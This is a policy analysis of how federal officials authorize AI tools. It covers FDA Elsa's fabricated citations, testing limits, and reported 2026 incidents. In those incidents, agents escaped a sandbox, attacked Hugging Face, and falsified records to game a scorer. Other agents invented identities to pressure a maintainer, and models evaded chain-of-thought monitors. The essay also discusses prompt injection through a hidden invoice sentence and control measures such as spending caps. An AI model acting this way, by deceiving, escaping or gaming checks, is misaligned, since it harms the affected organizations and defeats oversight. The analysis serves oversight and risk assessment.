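Two days after the FDA launched Elsa, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some employees found the tool accurate and helpful while others said it could give wrong answers. In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One of CNN's sources said "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable".

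An FDA reviewer said in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* that Elsa had made up FDA guidance documents, with quotations plausible enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for them. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cited guidance.

Officials gave different answers. Makary said that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told Engadget that CNN had mischaracterized the information and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. But The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reported that the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem. An HHS spokesperson also told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", and said that the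 FDA had responded with guardrails, disclaimers and training.

These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous employees, and nobody has published how many answers Elsa got wrong. They are good evidence that a tool in a highly secure cloud produced false content, but they don't show how often. An official deciding in July 2025 whether to let Elsa continue would have had anecdotes of errors and denials, but no error rate.

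The second signature, on an OMB impact assessment, probably didn't cover Elsa's errors. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, HHS put only two of its nearly 450 AI uses in that category, and neither belongs to the FDA. HHS therefore didn't class Elsa as high-impact, so OMB's rules didn't require anyone to test it before deployment or sign for its errors. HHS could argue that reviewers, rather than Elsa, decide whether a drug is safe. It has made a similar argument about other tools, saying their outputs aren't "a principal basis" for decisions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that this might be an "opportunistic reading" of the definition.

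### What breaks the calculation

If the FDA had tested Elsa on 3,000 questions before the launch and found no serious errors, the resulting upper bound of 0.1 percent on the rate of serious errors would still have depended on assumptions that might not hold in daily use.

The formula assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Suppose 5 percent of the claims agency's questions come from people with unusual family circumstances, the testers include no such questions, and the assistant gets one in ten of them seriously wrong. The test can then find no serious errors even though the overall rate is 0.5 percent, which is five times the bound and means 500 serious errors a day.

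Real questions can also require judgment that a test does not measure. In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a conference on food and drug law, Turow (2026) relates a warning from Steven Musser, a senior FDA scientist, that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without weighing the papers' quality. A test that checks whether the summary matches the papers would mark that answer correct, although a toxicologist might trust the three papers more than the hundred.

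The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers who ask 300 questions ten times each have 3,000 answers, but if the model repeats its mistakes each time, they have only about 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is close to 1 percent. Musser also noted that answers can vary from one query to the next, so repeating questions helps measure how consistent the model is on those 300 questions. It provides little information about questions the testers didn't ask.

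Recurring errors also occur in clusters. If the payment rate changes in January and the assistant keeps quoting the old one, everyone who asks about it gets the wrong answer. If 2 percent of questions are about the rate, that is 2,000 claimants a day, and 10,000 if the agency takes five days to notice. An official could not foresee this from an average of 100 errors a day. For systems that act at scale, Srivastava proposes that evaluators analyze at least one severe but plausible scenario as well as the average. Agencies that use the same model may also make the same mistake in the same week.

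Finally, a test covers only the version of the system that was tested. In early 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Anthropic model that Elsa ran on, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. A banner on an internal FDA website told staff that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. One employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and that Claude had no substitute for serious scientific work. Whether or not the employee was right about Claude, an official could have learned little about Elsa on Gemini from any error rate that the FDA had measured on Claude.

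Elsa retrieves passages from the FDA's documents and gives them to the model with prepared instructions. Its builders had tuned both the retrieval and the instructions to Claude, so Chew and Yang expected that the FDA would have to rebuild and revalidate the whole chain. They wrote during the switch and had not measured its effects, and the FDA doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after comparison.

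Srivastava proposes a way to handle such changes without repeating every test. The agency records which components each piece of evidence depends on, including the model, the instructions and the data, and how critical each one is. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a retest, and a small patch requires only a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Srivastava admits that the scheme doesn't catch many small patches that add up to a large change. The thresholds are also illustrative, but the scheme would give an official a rule for when an accuracy result expires, which DoD's guide lacks.

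### How much can human reviewers catch?

Agencies usually respond to concerns about errors by pointing to the people who check the output. When FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026, it stated that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" (FDA, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, FDA officials describe the approach as "human in the lead" and say that AI isn't making regulatory decisions, although they wouldn't rule that out in future.

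If clerks review the model's answers and catch nine errors in ten, the claims agency benefits as much as it would from a tenfold cut in the model's error rate. The official needs evidence that the clerks catch that many, and the agency can get it by having a supervisor mix answers containing deliberate errors into their normal work. If they catch all 29 of 29 planted errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the share they miss is 10 percent. Combined with 3,000 error-free trials of the model, this bounds the errors that reach claimants at 0.01 percent, or ten a day. Because each bound could be wrong, the official can have only about 90 percent confidence in the combined figure.

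The planted errors must resemble the model's own. Measuring the model's and the reviewers' failure rates separately and multiplying them assumes that their failures are independent. Srivastava describes two safeguards that fail 10 percent and 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 2 percent of the time, but if they fail on the same cases, it could be 10 percent. A fabricated study with a believable title and real authors is the sort of error that a tired reviewer would miss.

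For the same reason, Srivastava does not count human review as a safeguard merely because an agency requires it. Evaluators should measure how well it works under a realistic workload, including how often reviewers defer to the machine and how often they reject correct answers. If reviewers cannot block or reverse an action, the agency cannot claim any protection from human oversight.

Having people check every answer is often too much work. At three minutes an answer, checking 100,000 answers a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts, and the agency would probably have no reason to use the assistant. Reviewers would also rarely see a serious error. If one answer in 1,000 had such an error, someone checking 160 answers a day would come across one about every six working days. That person might understandably begin to skim, but the agency's records would still show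 that a human had checked every answer.

The FDA faces a version of this problem. Turow reports that its staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews, and that AI is reducing that burden dramatically. Checking every output uses up some of the time saved. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, argues that verification could even lengthen reviews, and that reviewers who rely on the tool may gradually lose the skill to spot its errors. Athni also notes that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, which leaves fewer people to check the tool's output.

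The 2026 version of Elsa includes custom agents, and the FDA has begun connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Athni warns that a retrieval error that once affected one conversation could now spread through a review. At the conference Turow describes, FDA officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about drug promotion. An invented citation in such a letter would reach a company outside the agency, unlike the guidance that reviewers searched for on their own network.

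Final checks sometimes fail. In May 2025 the MAHA Commission, a federal commission on children's health, published a report that cited studies that don't exist, and whoever checked it before publication did not catch the false references. NOTUS writes that an AI tool may have been to blame. Nobody has confirmed that, or identified a tool that an official had authorized, so the episode is better evidence about review than about authorization.

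### When an official can accept the risk

Suppose the logistics command's assistant answers questions only about its own regulations and shows the passage behind each answer. Staff ask it 200 questions a day, and a wrong answer usually delays a shipment. The command has tested the finished system on a random sample of staff questions and has planted errors to see whether staff open the cited passage. An official who sees those results can accept the risk of error as meaningfully as the risk of the unpatched server. The letter can specify the tested version, the maximum error rate, the changes that require a retest and the office that must run it.

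DoD's guide leaves room for such a decision but warns that tailoring security requirements does not give organizations "the freedom to accept unmanageable risks". An error rate is hard to call manageable if nobody has measured it.

Redaction at the FDA is a closer call. According to Turow, officials reported 98 percent accuracy for AI-assisted removal of confidential commercial information from documents the agency releases to the public. The task is narrow and has right answers, and lawyers can check the result. But releasing a trade secret can't be undone, and it is a loss of confidentiality, which the official's signature plainly covers. The official would need to know whether the 2 percent error rate was measured before or after the lawyers' check, and whether it counts documents or individual passages.

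The claims agency's assistant is much harder to accept if it answers 100,000 claimants a day directly. Nobody reviews the answers, and 3,000 trials without a serious error are consistent with 100 serious errors a day. The official could still approve a smaller version that explains office hours and forms and passes eligibility questions to a clerk, or a trial with a few hundred claimants in which staff check every answer. These conditions reduce the number of uses or raise the share of errors caught, and setting them is quicker than finding 300,000 questions to test.

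An official can't reasonably accept the risk if the agency has no error rate for its own task, if a new model has replaced the one it tested and nobody has repeated the test, or if the only protection is busy staff and a disclaimer. A disclaimer warns staff that errors happen, but it doesn't show the official whether they occur in one answer in ten or one in ten thousand. The FDA now has a tool called REN Bench that checks language model output against the agency's own data. If the official who authorizes Elsa received the REN Bench results, with the number of trials and the version tested, that official could begin to judge whether the remaining errors are acceptable.

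## Can an official accept the risk of misalignment?

Testers can count a model's wrong answers so that an official can decide whether the number is tolerable, but misalignment is much harder to count. Suppose the logistics command is ready for the later version of its assistant, an agent that orders spare parts. The agent might place an order that nobody requested, or split a large order into small ones that no clerk has to approve so that the part arrives sooner. The usual risk estimate multiplies the likelihood of such an event by its impact. The command largely controls the impact, since it chooses what the agent can do. It has much less information about the likelihood, because few cases are on record, a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

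### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got past both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which federal customers had received a day before the attack began.

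OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI, the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing.

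On this evidence, the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, by means nobody had authorized, and had no hidden aim. That makes the case more relevant to an ordinary agency, whose ordering agent would be in a milder version of the same position if it had to find a part that no approved supplier stocks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of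 the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so these agents didn't have to break out of their test environment.

On September 28 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI safety, cites an AISI evaluation in which Astra took malicious actions, including such attacks, up to 12 percent of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was in scope.

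### Turning counts into a likelihood

An official looking for a base rate might start with AISI's figures, in which agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs (8 percent). Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent), and one was among Sol's 35 (3 percent). Sol's two out-of-bounds actions both came from that run. The other five models had no such actions in 44 runs between them, which, by the rule of three, is still consistent with a rate of almost 7 percent.

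None of these figures transfers to the logistics command. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings. It had switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. The actions also weren't independent, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left.

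It is also somewhat unclear what counts as misalignment. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't tell the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI acknowledges that it hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Vague instructions make misalignment harder to measure. Still, a clerk who invented colleagues to get a purchase approved couldn't excuse it by saying that nobody had forbidden it, and an official should hold an agent to the same standard.

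The same model can also produce very different rates in different surroundings. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same cyber evaluation. With ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold. Suppose an agent exceeded its authority in 20 percent of tasks without those protections and 0.2 percent with them. At 50 tasks a day, it would cause ten incidents a day without them and one every ten days with them. The logistics command gets its model through a government cloud and writes its own instructions, so its rate could be anywhere between those two rates, or outside that range.

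Tests can disagree about which of two models is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and reports about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* puts the counts at 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly one task in 1,600 and one in 740. In another OpenAI test that Socket cites, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Sol ranked as safer than Astra, so an official deciding whether to upgrade from Sol to Astra would get opposite answers from OpenAI's tests and AISI's.

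*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI trained away particular symptoms. The less severe flags were almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol, which the paper calls hard to explain in any other way. That conclusion goes too far, since training may have worked best on the worst behavior. Astra is also more capable, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have started and failed to finish. That possibility gives an official little reassurance, because the harm comes from completed attacks.

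Another commentary on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, rejects any claim about a model's alignment that rests on counts from everyday tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The counts help in assessing everyday misbehavior, but much less in assessing the risk of a rare disaster. Even if none of 54,000 tasks had ended in disaster, the true rate could be as high as one in 18,000, and that limit would apply only to similar tasks.

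### When the model can recognize a test

An accuracy test works because the model has no reason to answer a question about shipping rules differently when a tester asks it. Misalignment tests can't rely on this, because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better as a result, it will look safer than it is.

OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its results for Astra, and cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also tracks how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. The agents in the July attack reasoned about this at length. Because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work, some learned to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. All the ones they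 noticed were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Monitoring is supposed to catch what tests miss. It relies mainly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that it asked for the bad behavior in these tests, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in coded text. An official can conclude that Astra is able to evade monitoring, but not that it tends to try.

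More reassuring evidence comes from an AISI study, published in April 2026, that tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, the study found no confirmed sabotage, and the models couldn't reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. This suggests that testers can build realistic tests, although the models studied included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are older and less capable than Mythos 5 and Astra.

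Believing that it is being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude acted on the real internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. If a model attacks a real company because it believes the company is imaginary, the attack doesn't show how it would treat a company it knew to be real. AISI has the same difficulty with its own incident because it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In October, AISI published an examination of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. As long as nobody knows whether a test overstates or understates the danger, an official can't correct for the error by adding a safety margin.

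### Evidence that stays with the developer

After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training. It found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during one training run, and that the training had rewarded them. Nobody outside the company had the training records needed to find this.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. When a related outage led to a security response on July 5, the leaders in charge didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They let the cyber evaluations resume, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. A federal official is much further from the evidence than those leaders were.

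Outside investigators had more access than any official could get, but it was still limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. They took no payment from the company and praised its staff for their openness. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Their agreement excluded the causes in training, the planned repairs and whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, which is what an official would most want to know. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts and couldn't rule out that Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

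According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation that covers the causes in training could take weeks or months. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release.

In a larger search of its records, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is probably the closest thing to a base rate that anyone has published, but only Anthropic could run the search, and it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior.

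### "Very low", "low" and safety cases

Developers summarize this evidence in judgments that an official can read. Anthropic first rated the risk from misaligned behavior in its models as "very low" and later as "low". It was candid in telling customers that the risk had gone up, but it didn't say by how much or what probability either rating represents. An assessor might still copy "low" into the agency's own risk matrix, where it means something else and could be mistaken for a measurement.

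AI developers' safety policies are often vague about how much risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Their plans for keeping control of a misaligned model mostly described research they hoped to do. The study covers what companies had put in writing by 2025, so some may do better in practice or have improved since.

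In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers usually make: that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. An official can look for the weak step in such an argument, which isn't possible when a developer only calls a model "safe".

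A safety case for Astra would have to rely mainly on safeguards. OpenAI can't argue that the model is incapable of serious cyber harm, because it says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The argument that Astra is unlikely to try depends on tests with the weaknesses already described. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it hadn't applied that monitoring to the evaluation. In a government system, some of the safeguards belong to the agency, so the developer can't complete the case alone.

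A company officer will have accepted the risk before any official sees the model, but the official may not be able to find out who. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policies, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, and most of the policies didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. After the July attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The RMF, by contrast, requires a named person to accept the risk.

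An official who relies on an assessor's judgment can send the assessor back with questions, and another assessor can repeat the test. Neither check is available for a developer's misalignment rating. The rating also concerns whether to offer the model to customers in general, while the official has to decide whether this agent should have this account on this network. NIST bars contractors from signing authorizations, and an official who simply copies the developer's rating has in effect let a contractor make the decision.

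The rating is still useful evidence. It deserves more weight when a company reports things that hurt its own sales, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Such a disclosure might persuade an official that the company is honest, but it wouldn't show that the company is right.

### Fifty systems, one model

Suppose 50 officials could each somehow establish that their own system has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious failure from misalignment. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5 percent. If all 50 systems run on one model, and all the risk comes from a flaw in that model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that they all fail together.

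| In one year | 50 independent risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given system fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more failures | About 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | Effectively zero | 1% |

Every authorization package would show the same 1 percent in both cases. Each official could reasonably accept it, but the government would face very different risks. One failed ordering system is an inconvenience, since staff can telephone the supplier or borrow another office's system. If 50 fail in the same week, the other office's system has failed too, and the tool that security staff use to investigate may have failed as well.

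Real systems would fall between the two columns, because each agency writes its own instructions and sets its own permissions. But if only a tenth of each system's risk came from the common model, all 50 would still fail together about one year in a thousand, and each package would still show a 1 percent risk.

The July attack gives some reason to doubt that agents misbehave independently. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack's main phase quickly joined in. Agents at separate agencies usually couldn't communicate as these did, but OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents apart. Buying from several developers would help only in part, because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI went out of bounds under the same conditions in AISI's exercise.

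Agencies already share models; GPT-5.6, for example, reached many of them through a few cloud services. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the National Security Agency and other US agencies as continuing to use Mythos after the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. Different parts of the government had reached opposite judgments about the same model, and neither side's judgment bound the other.

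### Would the risk executive function notice?

The RMF assigns a person or group, which NIST calls the risk executive function, to consider the risks of individual systems from the point of view of the whole organization. The senior risk official who advises on each authorization leads this function.

Inside one agency, the function could catch the shared-model problem if its staff knew which systems use which model and asked what would happen if that model failed. Officials' ordinary reports to colleagues wouldn't prompt the question, because a developer's rating of "low" doesn't count as a weakness that an official must report. Adding up the risks in the packages wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the average number of failures is the same whether the risks are independent or shared.

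Under the framework's common control authorization, one official accepts the risk of a safeguard that many systems share. This is a partial precedent, but no equivalent exists for the behavior of a shared model. FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Assess Only process each examine a shared service or model once, but for security rather than behavior.

The function is even weaker across agencies. If 20 agencies run the 50 systems, each agency's function covers only two or three of them. NIST cites Executive Order 13800, which requires agency heads to manage cybersecurity risk for the executive branch as a whole as well as for their own agency. CISA can order civilian agencies to fix a software flaw, but no authorizing official accepts risk for the whole executive branch, so nobody has to decide whether the combined risk of the 50 systems is acceptable.

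### The comparison with unknown vulnerabilities

Officials already accept risks that nobody can quantify, because every system they authorize contains undiscovered software flaws. If that is legitimate, it seems inconsistent to require a probability before they accept the risk of misalignment. A flaw in a common operating system threatens many agencies at once, so shared failure is not unique to AI.

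Agencies handle unknown flaws by limiting what a compromised system can reach, watching for odd behavior and preparing to recover. The same approach works on an AI agent. Tsipursky proposes in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* that controls should increase with what an AI system can reach and change, from tools that only advise, to agents that take reversible steps, to agents that can alter important records. He wants officials to ask what authority they are giving the system and what evidence justifies it.

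The logistics command could cap the agent at $2,000 an order and $10,000 a day, let it buy only from approved suppliers, and enforce these limits in the ordering system instead of in the agent's instructions. The agent could still split a large order into smaller ones, but it couldn't spend more than the daily cap. If a clerk reviews the orders each morning, the command could lose at most about $10,000 before someone notices. The official can accept a possible loss of that size without knowing how likely misalignment is.

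The comparison with software flaws is weaker when it comes to likelihood. Decades of experience and a public catalog of flaws show an official roughly how often a type of software needs urgent repair. For misalignment there are only a few incidents to go on, most of them from a single summer and from tests with some safeguards switched off. Any researcher with a copy of a program can search it for flaws, and those flaws are there whether or not anyone is testing, whereas a model may behave differently when it is tested. Testers can also confirm that a patch has fixed a flaw. Developers can train a model to misbehave less often, but nobody can yet confirm that the tendency is gone.

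One of the two risks can also make the other worse. In July the agents escaped OpenAI's test environment by finding previously unknown flaws in its software. An official who relies on a spending cap or a firewall to contain an agent is therefore also assuming that the agent can't find a way through it. That assumption is safe for a model that only summarizes reports, but an official who authorizes an agent that runs code on the network and has Astra's skills is accepting two unknown risks.

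An official also has to decide again whether to accept the risk whenever the model changes. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access in its tests acceptable with earlier models, but it writes that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable. An official with 300 systems and a few staff is less likely than AISI, whose whole job is to study these models, to notice in time that an old limit is no longer adequate for a new model.

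## Can an official accept the risk of misuse?

Misuse starts with a person's choice. An outsider may feed a model text that turns it against the agency, an employee with a valid account may use it to break the rules, or the agency itself may put it to a use that its developer forbids or the public would reject. An authorizing official can draw on security staff's decades of practice against intruders and dishonest employees, but those staff have much less practice at restraining their own leaders. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from its supply chain because of a dispute about who sets limits on the government's use of AI.

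### Outsiders and the text a model reads

Suppose a supplier hides a sentence in an invoice that tells the logistics command's ordering agent to double the order. By signing, the official accepts the risk of this attack, which is called prompt injection, but the usual defenses only partly prevent it. The supplier needs no password because the agent is supposed to read invoices. A program can check that a date field contains a date, but the description of the goods is free text, and language models have no dependable way to separate text they should act on from text they should only read.

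Access limits work better because they don't depend on the model detecting the attack. A $10,000 daily cap on the agent's spending, for example, still applies if the model follows the hidden sentence. Engineers can also use separation of duties, the old rule that no one person should control every stage of a transaction. One model could read the invoices and fill in a form with fixed fields, and another, which never receives the supplier's text, could place the order. The supplier could still put a false quantity on the form, but a clerk can easily check that number against the original request.

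As models become more capable, agencies give them more tools and longer tasks, so the same hidden sentence can do more damage. Attackers can also use capable models to write and refine their attacks. An error rate from a random sample of questions is a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker looks for the cases where the model fails and can try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With 500 attempts it is over 99 percent. The official should therefore assume that a patient attacker will get through, even if the assessment report shows that the model resisted 99 attacks in 100, and accept the risk only if the harm from a successful attack is tolerable.

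### Employees with valid accounts

NIST's control catalog already includes the main defenses against insiders. Access limits restrict employees to the files their jobs require, logs record who did what, and separation of duties stops the clerk who adds a supplier from also approving its payments. Insider-threat programs combine security, personnel and network records to find employees who may be stealing information or sabotaging systems. A 2011 executive order requires these programs at agencies that use classified networks.

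A capable model weakens some of these defenses. Limits on which documents a person can open work partly because reading takes time. A mechanic with access to 5,000 maintenance reports might read 30 in a day. An assistant could read them all and list the units with the fewest working vehicles, which no single report reveals. Carroll sees a similar danger in her proposal for AI agents that would collect security assessments from across the government, because the agents would also bring together information about each system's weaknesses. She would permanently exclude nuclear command systems from the proposal.

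Separation of duties relies on two people making separate judgments. If the clerk who prepares a payment and the supervisor who approves it both ask the same assistant whether it looks right, their two signatures may rest on the same judgment. A model can also supply skills that a dishonest employee lacks, such as programming or writing a convincing letter.

Logs become more informative, because employees often state in their prompts what they want, but they also become too long to read. Suppose 10,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, and one prompt in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. A filter that catches 90 percent of these attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other prompts would produce 18 real alerts a day and about 2,000 false ones. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 100 hours a day. Reviewers could concentrate on accounts with repeated alerts, but they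 might then miss an employee who needs only one harmful answer.

The filter may also do less in a government system than in a commercial product. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes this difference for Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. There are good reasons to keep a company from watching classified work, but the agency's own staff must then review the scores. An official who accepts the risk of insider misuse should know who reviews them and how often.

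### Uses that the agency's leaders order

An authorization covers a particular mission, so the official gets to judge a new use, but only if somebody recognizes it as new. Suppose the claims agency's leaders want to search claimants' letters for signs of undeclared income. Before language models, the agency would probably have had to buy or build a program, and the official would have seen an authorization package for it. If the agency's assistant can already read the letters, an employee only has to ask it a different question. The software, connections and accounts stay the same, so nothing in the inventory would prompt anyone to reopen the authorization.

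Suppose the official does hear about the plan. The head of the agency has ordered the search, and the agency's lawyers consider it lawful, but the official expects it to lead to false accusations against thousands of people. The official has grounds to object, since the risk the official is accepting includes harm to individuals. But the official's authority comes from the agency head, who can give the decision to someone else.

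The official is still well placed to judge how the search would work. He or she can ask for a test of how often the model wrongly reports undeclared income, require a clerk to read each letter before anyone acts on it, or refuse to sign and explain why. It is up to the agency's head, its lawyers, Congress and the courts to decide whether the government should search the letters at all. An official who tried to settle that question by withholding a security authorization would be going beyond the job, however good the reasons.

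### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers also limit how customers use their models through usage policies that customers agree to follow. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 the Pentagon policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the department used its models.

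The government approved Claude with the limits in place. The department's counterintelligence and security agency cleared Anthropic to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 GSA and the department authorized Claude at FedRAMP's High level and at Impact Levels 4 and 5. In July the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9 Hegseth ordered that an "any lawful use" provision go into every department contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he warned, he would designate it a supply chain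 risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, the formal decisions followed on March 3 under two laws, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems.

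These orders applied regardless of existing authorizations. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was "strictly prohibited." The refusal was not based on evidence about how the model behaved.

Courts have since reached different results under the two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the section 3252 designation. Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that the company didn't fit the law's definition, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary." She noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

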